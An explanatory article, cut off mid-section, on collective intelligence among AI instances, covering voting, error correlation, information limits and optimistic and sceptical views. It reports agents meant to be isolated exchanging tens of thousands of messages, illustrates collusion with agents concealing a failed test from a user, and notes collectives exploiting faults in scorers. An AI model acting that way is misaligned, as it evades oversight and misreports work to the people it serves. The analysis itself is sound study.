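# Collective intelligence among AI instances: its promise for global problems and the risks of coordination

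## Instances, collectives and the main views

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge better than its members could alone. Scholars first used the term for people and for social animals such as ants. It now also covers groups of AI systems, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once and let them exchange messages and divide up work. Some researchers hope that such groups will solve scientific and social problems that people have not been able to solve. Others expect little benefit beyond speed, or worry about what the systems might do together. These questions are becoming practical. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats it as plausible that AI systems will come to interact with one another more than people interact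 with people or with AI.

### What an instance is

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. An instance is one running copy of the model. It works from a text called its context, which contains the instructions, the user's request and whatever the instance has read or written so far. A program uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), then draws one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. An agent is an instance that also has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps towards a goal. A collective is a group of agents that exchange information or divide work.

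Two instances of the same model share weights, so they have the same knowledge, gaps and habits of reasoning from training. Their contexts differ, since one may have read a chemistry paper and the other a court ruling, and their tools and permissions may differ too. They can also diverge by chance. The program usually draws each token at random from the computed probabilities, so two instances with identical instructions can begin a proof in different ways, and every later step builds on that beginning. How much variety this produces is disputed. Instances that share a model, training data or input are liable to correlated errors, meaning they make the same mistake together.

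What an instance reads or writes during a task does not change the model's weights, so whatever it works out exists only in its context, which has a maximum length. In a research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the limit was 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted in his notes on that system that the lead agent began by saving its plan to a separate memory, because the software would cut off text beyond the limit, possibly including the plan. Any agent on a long task has the same reason to keep notes outside its context.

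Another instance with access to those notes can read them too, so instances can also use them to communicate. Agents sometimes find such channels where nobody intended any. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

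### How instances pool what they know

The simplest method requires no contact between instances. A program asks many instances the same question separately and takes the most common answer, or the average if the answer is a number. A variant keeps the attempt that scores best on some test. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same task, as an example of the parallel attempts these methods rely on.

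Agents can also send each other messages. A message enters the recipient's context and affects what the recipient writes next, as a user's words would, whether or not the message is true. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), the leading laboratories and start-ups are pushing tools that give agents email, message boards and contact with other agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort in which about 10,000 agents worked at once and could message one another.

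A shared store is a message board, file area or library that several agents can read from and write to. Unlike a message, an entry in a store doesn't have to be addressed to anyone, and it can remain after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. For example, an agent that starts on Thursday can continue a program that another agent left unfinished on Monday. Software projects are the most common example, and Anthropic lists shared codebases among the places where agents increasingly work.

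Many commercial systems use an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, one agent plans the enquiry and creates others that search in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context, so the group can go through far more text than one context would hold. However, the orchestrator usually sees only a short report from each sub-agent and misses whatever the report leaves out. Willison relays that early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 sub-agents for simple queries, and that agents distracted one another with too many updates. Developers fixed these problems mostly by rewriting the instructions. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that instructions would not remain the main way to coordinate agents, and that developers would train models specifically to work in groups.

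Training can also pool knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs many instances on practice tasks, scores their attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful ways of working more likely. Every later instance benefits without having to read anything. Work done for customers can in principle reach the weights too. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from two outside researchers' use of its products had helped to improve its models. Training is slower than sending a message and harder to inspect, since nobody can tell from the weights where each lesson came from.

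Developers use all five methods in 2026 and combine them freely. For example, an orchestrator may keep its plan in a shared store, send messages to its sub-agents and resolve an uncertain point by asking several of them separately.

### Where a group's advantage comes from

Research on people offers a way to study whether a group has intelligence beyond its members' individual talents. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, and tested 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in one study and 44 per cent in another. A group's score on this factor predicted its performance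 on a further task better than its members' average or highest intelligence did. Factor scores were higher in groups whose members read others' emotions well and took more equal turns in conversation.

This well-known finding has replicated inconsistently. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed the later studies and found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors failed in part or completely, while every attempt that involved the original group succeeded. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. So it would be rash to assume that a collective of AI instances has one general level of ability that a short test could measure. It is safer to ask where a group's advantage on a given task comes from, and there are three possible sources.

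One is combining judgements. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that if every voter is more likely than not to be right, and each errs independently of the others, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 11 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 voters this rises to about 98 per cent. This gain depends on the voters' independence. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the remaining one, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as that voter alone.

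*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) reserves "wisdom of crowds" for this pooling of separate judgements and "collective intelligence" for what people achieve by interacting. Interaction can make the pooled judgement worse. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports from earlier experiments that when people see one another's answers, their range of opinion narrows, the group's error grows and its members become too confident.

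Division of labour, by contrast, does not require agents to repeat each other's judgements. Ten agents can read ten archives in the time one agent needs to read one. The gain depends on how much of the task can be done in parallel. If 10 hours of a 100-hour job consist of steps that must be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish it in less than 10 hours. Extra agents also need instructions and must avoid interfering with each other's work. Hemmatian and colleagues note that in human groups, the returns to adding members diminish and can even become negative.

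Members can also build on one another's discoveries. One agent proves a minor result, a second notices that it removes an obstacle in a different approach, and a third completes an argument that none of them had been pursuing at the start. Much of science proceeds this way. Limiting contact between members can sometimes help. In experiments that Hemmatian and colleagues review, partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones at innovations that required members to combine separately developed lines of work. When everyone hears everything at once, the group tends to settle early on the best idea so far and abandon less promising ones, including one it may need later.

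For AI instances there is a further complication, which is that a hundred agents also use something like a hundred times as much computing as one. An agent allowed to think for longer often does better too, so a group's success may come from the size of its budget and owe nothing to its being a group. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to separate the two with a ratio that they call collaboration gain:

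Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the performance of the group, and Φ_S is the best performance that a single agent can reach with the same total resources. If the group solves 75 problems in a set and the single agent solves 60, Γ is 1.25, and working together has helped. If both solve 60, Γ is 1, and the group has done no better than a single agent given the same extra computing. A weak strategy for the single agent makes the group look better than it should. The ratio also depends on what counts as a resource. A comparison that fixes only the number of tokens leaves out the time people spend waiting, and a group may be worth using just because it finishes sooner.

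### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to each other's, whether or not anyone asked them to. Two people walking toward each other on a narrow pavement coordinate when each steps to their own left to pass. Neither gives anything up, and each only needs to know what the other will do.

Hemmatian and colleagues define cooperation as sustaining action that benefits the group but disadvantages the individual who takes it. Flatmates who take turns cleaning a shared kitchen are cooperating in this sense. On any given evening, each would be better off leaving the dishes to someone else, but all would be worse off if everyone did.

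Collusion is coordination against the interests or instructions of the people the agents work for. Two employees who clock each other in so that both can arrive late are colluding against their employer, even if they are excellent colleagues to each other and one takes a personal risk to cover for the other. An observer therefore cannot recognise collusion from friendliness or efficiency alone, and must also know whom the parties work for and what those people wanted. Two agents that agree on which half of a program each will test are coordinating usefully, but they are colluding if they agree to conceal a failed test from the user. The messages between them may look much the same in both cases.

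### Problems of discovery and problems of collective action

People who hope that AI will solve global problems often have a vaccine or a new material in mind. These are problems of discovery. Nobody yet knows the answer, but once somebody finds it, others can check it and use it. More searching, by more agents or better ones, directly helps solve such problems.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends partly on discoveries, such as cheaper batteries, but it is also a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing although all would be better off if all contributed. Suppose that each of ten countries can pay 5 to cut its emissions, and that each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. A country that holds back while the other nine cut receives 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a country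 is better off by 4 if it does not cut, so if all ten reason this way, no country cuts and none gains anything.

The countries in the example already have enough information, and a cleverer analyst would only confirm to each government that it gains by holding back. An agreement that the countries can enforce would help, and so would a change in the costs, which discovery can bring about. If new technology brought the cost of a cut below 1, each country would gain from cutting, regardless of what its neighbours did, and the conflict would disappear. Discoveries can also depend on agreement, since a vaccine that works still leaves governments to argue over who pays for doses in poor countries.

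### Four views and six questions

Four views recur in the debate about AI collectives. The most hopeful is that collectives of instances will achieve what no single mind, human or artificial, can. Sceptics reply that copies of one model finish work sooner but can do little that one copy could not do with the same amount of computing. Others are more alarmed and see coordination itself as the danger, because agents that can work together can do so against the people they work for. The fourth view is that many AI systems under common rules can be both useful and safe, much as laws and institutions let people with different aims work side by side.

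These views are not all exclusive, and someone could hold the first and the third together. They part on six questions.

1. Do many instances beat one given equal computing? If not, the hopeful view loses most of its ground, though speed keeps its value.
2. Do copies correct or repeat each other's errors? Voting and mutual checking help only so far as instances of one model fail in different places.
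3. What holds global problems back? Collectives promise much more if the obstacle is missing knowledge than if it is conflicting interests.
4. Do AI instances coordinate without permission? The alarmed view needs more than the bare possibility; it needs agents that do so in practice, and in ways that matter.
5. Do well-behaved instances make a well-behaved group? If they do, developers can test for misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intend) one instance at a time.
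6. Can rules and open channels contain the harm? The case for many systems under common rules depends on people being able to read what agents write to each other, and on the rules still holding when an agent could do better by breaking them.

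## The case for collectives of AI instances

The hopeful view predates today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far above the human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

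This definition is demanding because companies and research institutes also count as cognitive systems. A thousand agents that finish a software project over a weekend don't come close to meeting it. But no single member has to be brilliant. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Adding AI instances mostly requires buying more computing power, but the optimists also have to show that the instances can be organised.

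### The multi-agent pathway

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes four pathways from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The four pathways, which could run in parallel, are more computing power, more data and larger models; a new kind of algorithm; AI systems that speed up AI research; and large collectives of human-level agents.

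The collective pathway matters most if the others stall. Suppose that individual systems stop improving near the human level while computing continues to grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple the work that the same hardware can do. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective computing. After ten years, that growth would allow ten billion instances for each one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They stress that all these numbers are uncertain. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall about fourfold a year, or roughly a millionfold in ten years. They find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level instances, each running far faster than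 at first, could fail to amount to superintelligence.

These instances would still need a way to work together, and Genewein and colleagues consider two. In a decentralised collective, agents buy and sell services, and prices and auctions direct work to whoever does it best. In a centralised one, a few agents gather information and plan for the rest. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can listen to 10,000 people, but an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Either arrangement lets specialists divide a problem too large for one context. The group might then act as an agent itself, as a corporation does, with aims that differ from its members' aims.

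Specialisation could also lead to further specialisation. If it saves resources, the collective can use the savings to run more agents, and a larger collective can support narrower specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however many scientific texts he owned. But they concede that specialists in current AI collectives are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

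Their list of possible bottlenecks includes shortages of training data, money and energy, the limits of present neural networks, a deliberate slowdown by governments or the public, and the tendency of research to get harder as a field matures. A collective of AI instances could help with the last of these. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but the owner of a large computing fleet could probably start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by interrupting other work. This would speed up only the thinking, because the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

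The abstraction barrier, as the report calls it, is a more awkward possibility. AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a modern model with only pre-Newtonian science in its training data could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that a collective might reach superintelligence even if this barrier kept each member at the human level. But it's hard to see how numbers alone would help, because copies with the same training would face the same barrier. New concepts would probably have to come from contact with the physical world, which a collective can't speed up very much.

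Another bottleneck is evaluation. A group with a lot of computing power and an automatic scorer will find whatever earns a high score, including by exploiting faults in the scorer, and nobody yet has a fast, general test for work that exceeds human ability. Genewein and colleagues also leave open how much near-identical language-model instances can gain from working as a group. Human organisations benefit from differences among their members, which copies largely lack, so the copies' errors are liable to be correlated.

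### Intelligence as a product of groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that past leaps in intelligence were social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations without having to rediscover all of it, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy later stored social intelligence in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come in the same way, from billions of people and a much larger number of AI agents working in shifting combinations, rather than from a single giant mind that improves itself.

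Bostrom argues that humans owe much of their advantage over other animals to a better cognitive architecture, and less to belonging to an enormous collective. He cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence. Both explanations could be right if humans first needed good enough brains and then gained the rest of their advantage by accumulating knowledge together. In that case, human history supports optimism about AI collectives only if today's models are already good enough to begin accumulating knowledge.

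Evans and colleagues also argue that the long chain of thought a reasoning model writes before it answers already contains a conversation among several voices, which they call a society of thought. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-authored. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models of the same families. They then used another language model to look for conversational behaviour in the written reasoning.

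In texts of similar length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask questions and answer them, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective. The gaps for QwQ-32B were larger, at 46 and 38 points. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking assumptions. DeepSeek-R1 also used more of this back-and-forth on harder problems.

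To test whether the conversation causes better reasoning, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers. Accuracy over 1,024 problems rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and it fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed the pattern instead. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers in the proper format still developed conversational habits. Small models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, particularly early on.

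The intervention is good evidence that something about this style helps, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from having several voices. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the large gain was specific to that one marker of surprise. Strengthening that marker also made the model verify its work much more often, but a person working alone can also say "oh, wait" and check a sum. Kim and colleagues showed that their judging model could usually tell the speakers apart in transcripts of human debates, but this does not establish that a text with one author contains more than one speaker.

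The finding also may not support the case for collectives, because all the voices belong to one instance with one context, and a model that can argue productively with itself may not need other instances. Evans and colleagues reply that a chain of thought is like the transcript of a single town-hall meeting, while effective groups have specialists, a hierarchy and several discussions going on at once. They imagine an agent that creates a small society to tackle a hard problem. Its members create further societies for the parts they cannot solve, and each society dissolves when its work is finished. Kim and colleagues did not test anything like this.

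### Cavemen and a country of geniuses

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning and multi-agent systems at OpenAI, made a similar historical argument in the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Cavemen had the same anatomy as people today but built no semiconductors or nuclear reactors. Brown attributes the difference to thousands of years in which billions of people cooperated and competed. He calls today's AIs the cavemen of AI, and thinks that billions of them, given a long time to build a civilisation, could produce things and answer questions far beyond what they can manage now.

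The comparison with cavemen is imperfect because language models learn from what human societies have accumulated. Evans and colleagues therefore describe them as the cultural ratchet in computational form. But an instance has no reliable way to add to that stock, since its discoveries disappear with its context unless somebody stores them or trains on them. A civilisation of AIs would have to keep those discoveries, discard the mistakes among them and make the rest easy to find.

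Brown is also cautious about the most obvious method, letting models play against themselves until they surpass people, as AlphaZero did in Go. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play in such games converges on a strategy that does not lose, on average, to any opponent. Self-play has no such guarantee outside these games, and in the interview Brown expected very strange behaviour if developers applied it to mathematics. He also named cost and waiting time as limits on very long runs. It takes three weeks to find out whether a three-week run worked, and far longer to test a drug meant to extend life.

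Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of instances of it. He expects each instance to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks skilled researchers matter greatly in biology because a tiny number of people make most of the major discoveries, and often the same people make several, which chance alone would not explain. If he is right, a large supply of first-rate researchers should produce many more such discoveries.

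Amodei's main prediction, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which he believes could bring cures for most diseases. This tenfold acceleration is modest for millions of researchers who each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, writing that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. Trials and politics also limit what AI could achieve. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei also warned in a January 2026 essay that his country of geniuses might be the most serious national security threat in a century and might arrive within one to two years.

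### What copies have that colleagues lack

Much of the optimism about AI collectives rests on things they can do that human organisations cannot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes these in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he wrote with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the consequences of its being digital. He is only 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right.

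Copying is the most certain of these advantages. A company that wants another excellent engineer has to find one and wait while they learn how things are done, but it can copy a trained model at once. Because this spreads the cost of training over every copy, the company can afford to give the model much deeper expertise. Patel adds that a company could duplicate whole teams that work well together. Genewein and colleagues note that an instance's memory can also be copied, so a hundred agents can start work after only one has read the files. This is possible with present systems. But running the copies still costs money, and the other ninety-nine agents will share any misunderstanding the original had of the files.

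Shared memory is a real but limited advantage. Notes in a shared store are not lost when someone forgets or retires, but reading them takes up context. If 1,000 agents each write 10,000 tokens of notes, they produce 10 million tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token context fifty times. Somebody has to select and summarise the notes, and will leave things out, as human managers do. Patel expects future agents to exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication. But he also wonders whether it would be better to keep them writing in discrete tokens, because compressing a thought can turn information into insight. Genewein and colleagues report a related argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who thinks people form deep abstractions partly because they communicate so slowly.

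Merging is the advantage with the greatest potential. In Patel's example, a central AI at Google sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, which no human executive can do. Instances that share a model can in principle pool the adjustments to their weights, as happens in training. But the weights normally stay fixed once a model is in use, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the unsolved problems. They also caution that an agent sometimes can't learn how to make another agent's decisions just by watching its actions, because a record of what it did may not show why. For now, copies mostly pass on what they learn at work by writing it down.

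Finally, copies have no careers to protect. Employees may hide a mistake, defend a failing project or hoard information because their pay and standing depend on it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where the person doing the work has different interests from the person it is for. Patel thinks this problem would vanish inside a firm staffed by copies. He also expects it to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would know no more than they do now while the AIs running the company knew everything. His first claim is hasty, because an agent with no salary can still pursue something other than what its employer wants if its training gave it the wrong aims, and its copies would share them. Ambition can also be useful among human employees, since a rival may have good reason to expose a colleague's error.

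### Whether institutions need centuries

One objection is that a million capable agents might not work together effectively without institutions comparable to courts, companies, scientific journals and double-entry bookkeeping. People took centuries to develop these and learned from many failures along the way.

Evans and colleagues answer that AI collectives can start with the institutions people already have. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever occupies them. Agents could fill such roles too, and their training data contain a great deal about how the roles work. On this view, people took centuries to invent these institutions, but borrowing them is much quicker. Patel replies that automated firms could also improve on these institutions faster than people have. He draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who observes that successful companies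 do not take over the economy by reproducing themselves, because they consist of people and cannot copy their own culture. A firm made of software could make a hundred copies of itself, vary them and keep the best. Genewein and colleagues likewise find it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually evolve much faster than human culture, since people have to compress what they know into speech or writing for others to reconstruct.

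Borrowing is the stronger of these replies, although human institutions rely on pressures that agents may not feel. A witness tells the truth partly from fear of prison, and a scientist checks a result partly because a retraction would be humiliating. Designers would need substitutes for those pressures. Evolution among firms needs a way to tell good variants from bad ones. Patel accepts this and expects market profits and losses to provide it. A thousand versions of a company can plan next year's products in an afternoon, but they will still have to wait to see which products customers buy.

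## The case that copies add speed rather than ability

Sceptics accept that a developer can run a thousand instances at once, and that the thousand will usually beat one instance making a single quick attempt. They doubt that the instances gain much from being a group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a group's apparent gain over that single attempt into two parts:

apparent gain = (group score − best score without communication) + (best score without communication − score of one quick attempt)

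As in the collaboration gain ratio, the approach without communication gets the same total computing budget as the group. Its best score may come from longer thinking or from a vote on separate answers. Suppose that one quick attempt solves 60 per cent of a set of problems, the group solves 70 per cent, and the best approach without communication solves 72 per cent. The group's 10-point gain over the quick attempt then combines a 12-point gain from extra computing with a 2-point loss from communication. Sceptics expect the first bracket, which measures the effect of communication, to be close to zero or negative for most groups of copies.

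### What majority voting requires

Condorcet's result about majorities, known as his jury theorem, rests on a sum of simple probabilities. If an odd number N of voters each have probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(N,k) p^k (1−p)^(N−k), summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, well short of the 98 per cent for 101 voters. Numbers make things worse if p is below a half. At 40 per cent each, three voters produce a correct majority 35 per cent of the time, and 101 voters about 2 per cent.

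Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the voters err independently, which a secret ballot does not ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room. It describes a revised theorem in which such common causes lead voters to do well on some cases and badly on others. Larger groups are still more reliable under this theorem, but their reliability levels off below certainty, because a misleading witness will fool most of the jury whatever its size.

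*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats instances of one model that receive the same question as independent draws from the model's possible answers. The instances do not communicate, but their successes are correlated across questions because a question that is hard for one is hard for all. As the number of instances grows, a vote among them settles on the answer the model gives most often.

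If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of a hundred true-or-false questions correctly, a majority vote among enough instances will get nearly all of them right. If it instead has an 80 per cent chance on 60 of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the other 40, its average is still 60 per cent, but a large vote will get the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong. The vote then scores 60 per cent, the same as one instance.

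### Counting independent judges

Statisticians measure this dependence with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose that N judges each estimate a quantity, that each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters), and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as judges join, because their separate slips cancel out. The first term doesn't contain N at all. With independent judges the variance would be σ²/N, so setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as good as the correlated group:

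N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which analyzes language models that act as judges, points out that this effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies count as about two.

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also uses the formula to estimate the results of votes, treating a correlated vote as an independent vote with only N_eff voters. By this method, a thousand voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, with ρ = 0.5, produce a correct majority about 61 per cent of the time. The method is approximate. In the true-or-false example, where ρ is 0.25, it gives about 66 per cent for a very large vote, but the true figure is 60.

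Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias. If every instance underestimates the cost of a bridge by a fifth, so does their average. Fortuna and Bertalanič write the expected squared error of an average as b² + σ²/N_eff, where b is the bias and adding more judges can reduce only the second term.

Instances of one model should have a high ρ because they have the same weights and often the same instructions. If the training data give the wrong boiling point for a solvent, every instance is liable to start from the wrong figure. Random sampling may change an answer's wording and reasoning, but it is much less likely to change a mistaken belief. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that systematic errors shared by agents with the same model and prompt can outweigh the gains from combining their answers. Other mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign, are independent,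 and voting removes those well. ρ therefore depends on the task. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute about 87 per cent of the squared error in rough numerical estimates to biases shared by a model's samples.

Giving agents different models, training data, documents, tools or tasks should lower ρ. An agent that measures a temperature can catch an error made by one that looked it up, and an agent told to refute a proof may notice a gap that its author missed. Hidenori Tanaka, a physicist of AI at NTT Research, made the case for variety to Engelland (2026) in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, saying that ten versions of himself would of course all vote the same way.

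Adding different models to a group can make it less accurate if the new models are less able. Suppose that one model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time, all independently. Their majority is right 79 per cent of the time, so the user would do better to ask the best model alone. Giving the best model more weight solves this, but only if somebody knows which model it is.

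Discussion won't necessarily help copies either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who already reason alike and know the same things have little to gain from deliberating. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to show that talking can even lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 per cent chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 20 per cent chance of switching to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60 per cent. A group that starts at 70 per cent falls to 65 per cent after one round. The model assumes that these chances stay the same however many agents are right, so it underestimates the value of discussion wherever a good argument is easier to defend than a bad one.

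Correlation also makes agreement look more convincing than it is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses committees of agents that approve or reject a proposal. If their votes are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because they may all have missed the same flaw. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) addresses this by examining the reasoning behind the answers as well as counting them.

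### What a message can carry

Agents that divide up a task have to tell each other what they have found. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from information theory that this puts the group at a disadvantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in one agent's context, and M a message that the agent writes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality then states that

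I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

Suppose a detective's file narrows eight equally likely suspects down to two. No summary of that file can justify narrowing them to one, though a poor summary may leave four. If each new summary is written only from the previous one, more information can be lost at every step, and later summaries can't recover it.

To prove this, suppose a second agent has the best possible method for answering from the message. An agent with the full context could write the same message, read it and apply the same method, so it can do at least as well. It may do better, because it can also use whatever the message left out.

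This shows less than it first appears to, because it compares the message with the full context of a single agent that uses that context perfectly. Real groups often work in other conditions.

Communication can add information when agents hold different evidence, even if no agent's evidence is useful alone. Suppose three people each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results doesn't help answer it, but knowing all three does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a version of this example to show the effect. When all the agents start with the same input and have no outside source, messages between them can't add information.

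A single agent that received all three results would do just as well. Separate sources give a group an advantage only if something keeps the sources apart, such as privacy rules that prevent two hospitals from sharing their records. Pooling information can also fail. In Tanaka and Liza Pavlova's flag game, which Engelland describes, each agent saw a small piece of a national flag and the group had to name the country. Accuracy rose up to about 16 agents and then fell, as larger groups split into camps whose members heard mostly from neighbours.

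The context may also be too long for the agent to use well. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* explains that language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts and have more trouble separating what matters from noise as a text grows. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing C with a degraded version. The inequality doesn't guarantee that this version is better than a set of good messages written from the original. Ten agents that each read a tenth of an archive carefully may therefore give an orchestrator more information than one agent can extract from the whole. In Tran and Kiela's tests, teams outperformed the single agent once the text was badly corrupted.

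Partial results that can be checked matter most to hopes for scientific discovery. The inequality concerns information and does not measure the work needed to use it. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, so the message "try 97" gives a perfect reasoner no new information. But it is very helpful to anyone with limited time, because one division confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97. A proved lemma or a program that passes its tests can save other agents work in the same way. Running an experiment goes further because it produces evidence that no agent had before. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accordingly stresses that the argument does not prove that debate must do worse than voting when both use the same number of tokens, so only a test can settle the question.

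### Why the hundredth agent adds less

Even agents that make no mistakes get in one another's way. They duplicate work, wait for each other and spend time reading messages. Economists summarise these losses in human teams with a parameter λ, which the philosopher Toby Ord has applied to AI agents. In his explanation, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, they call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. If N agents work on a task, their effective labour is

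L = N^λ

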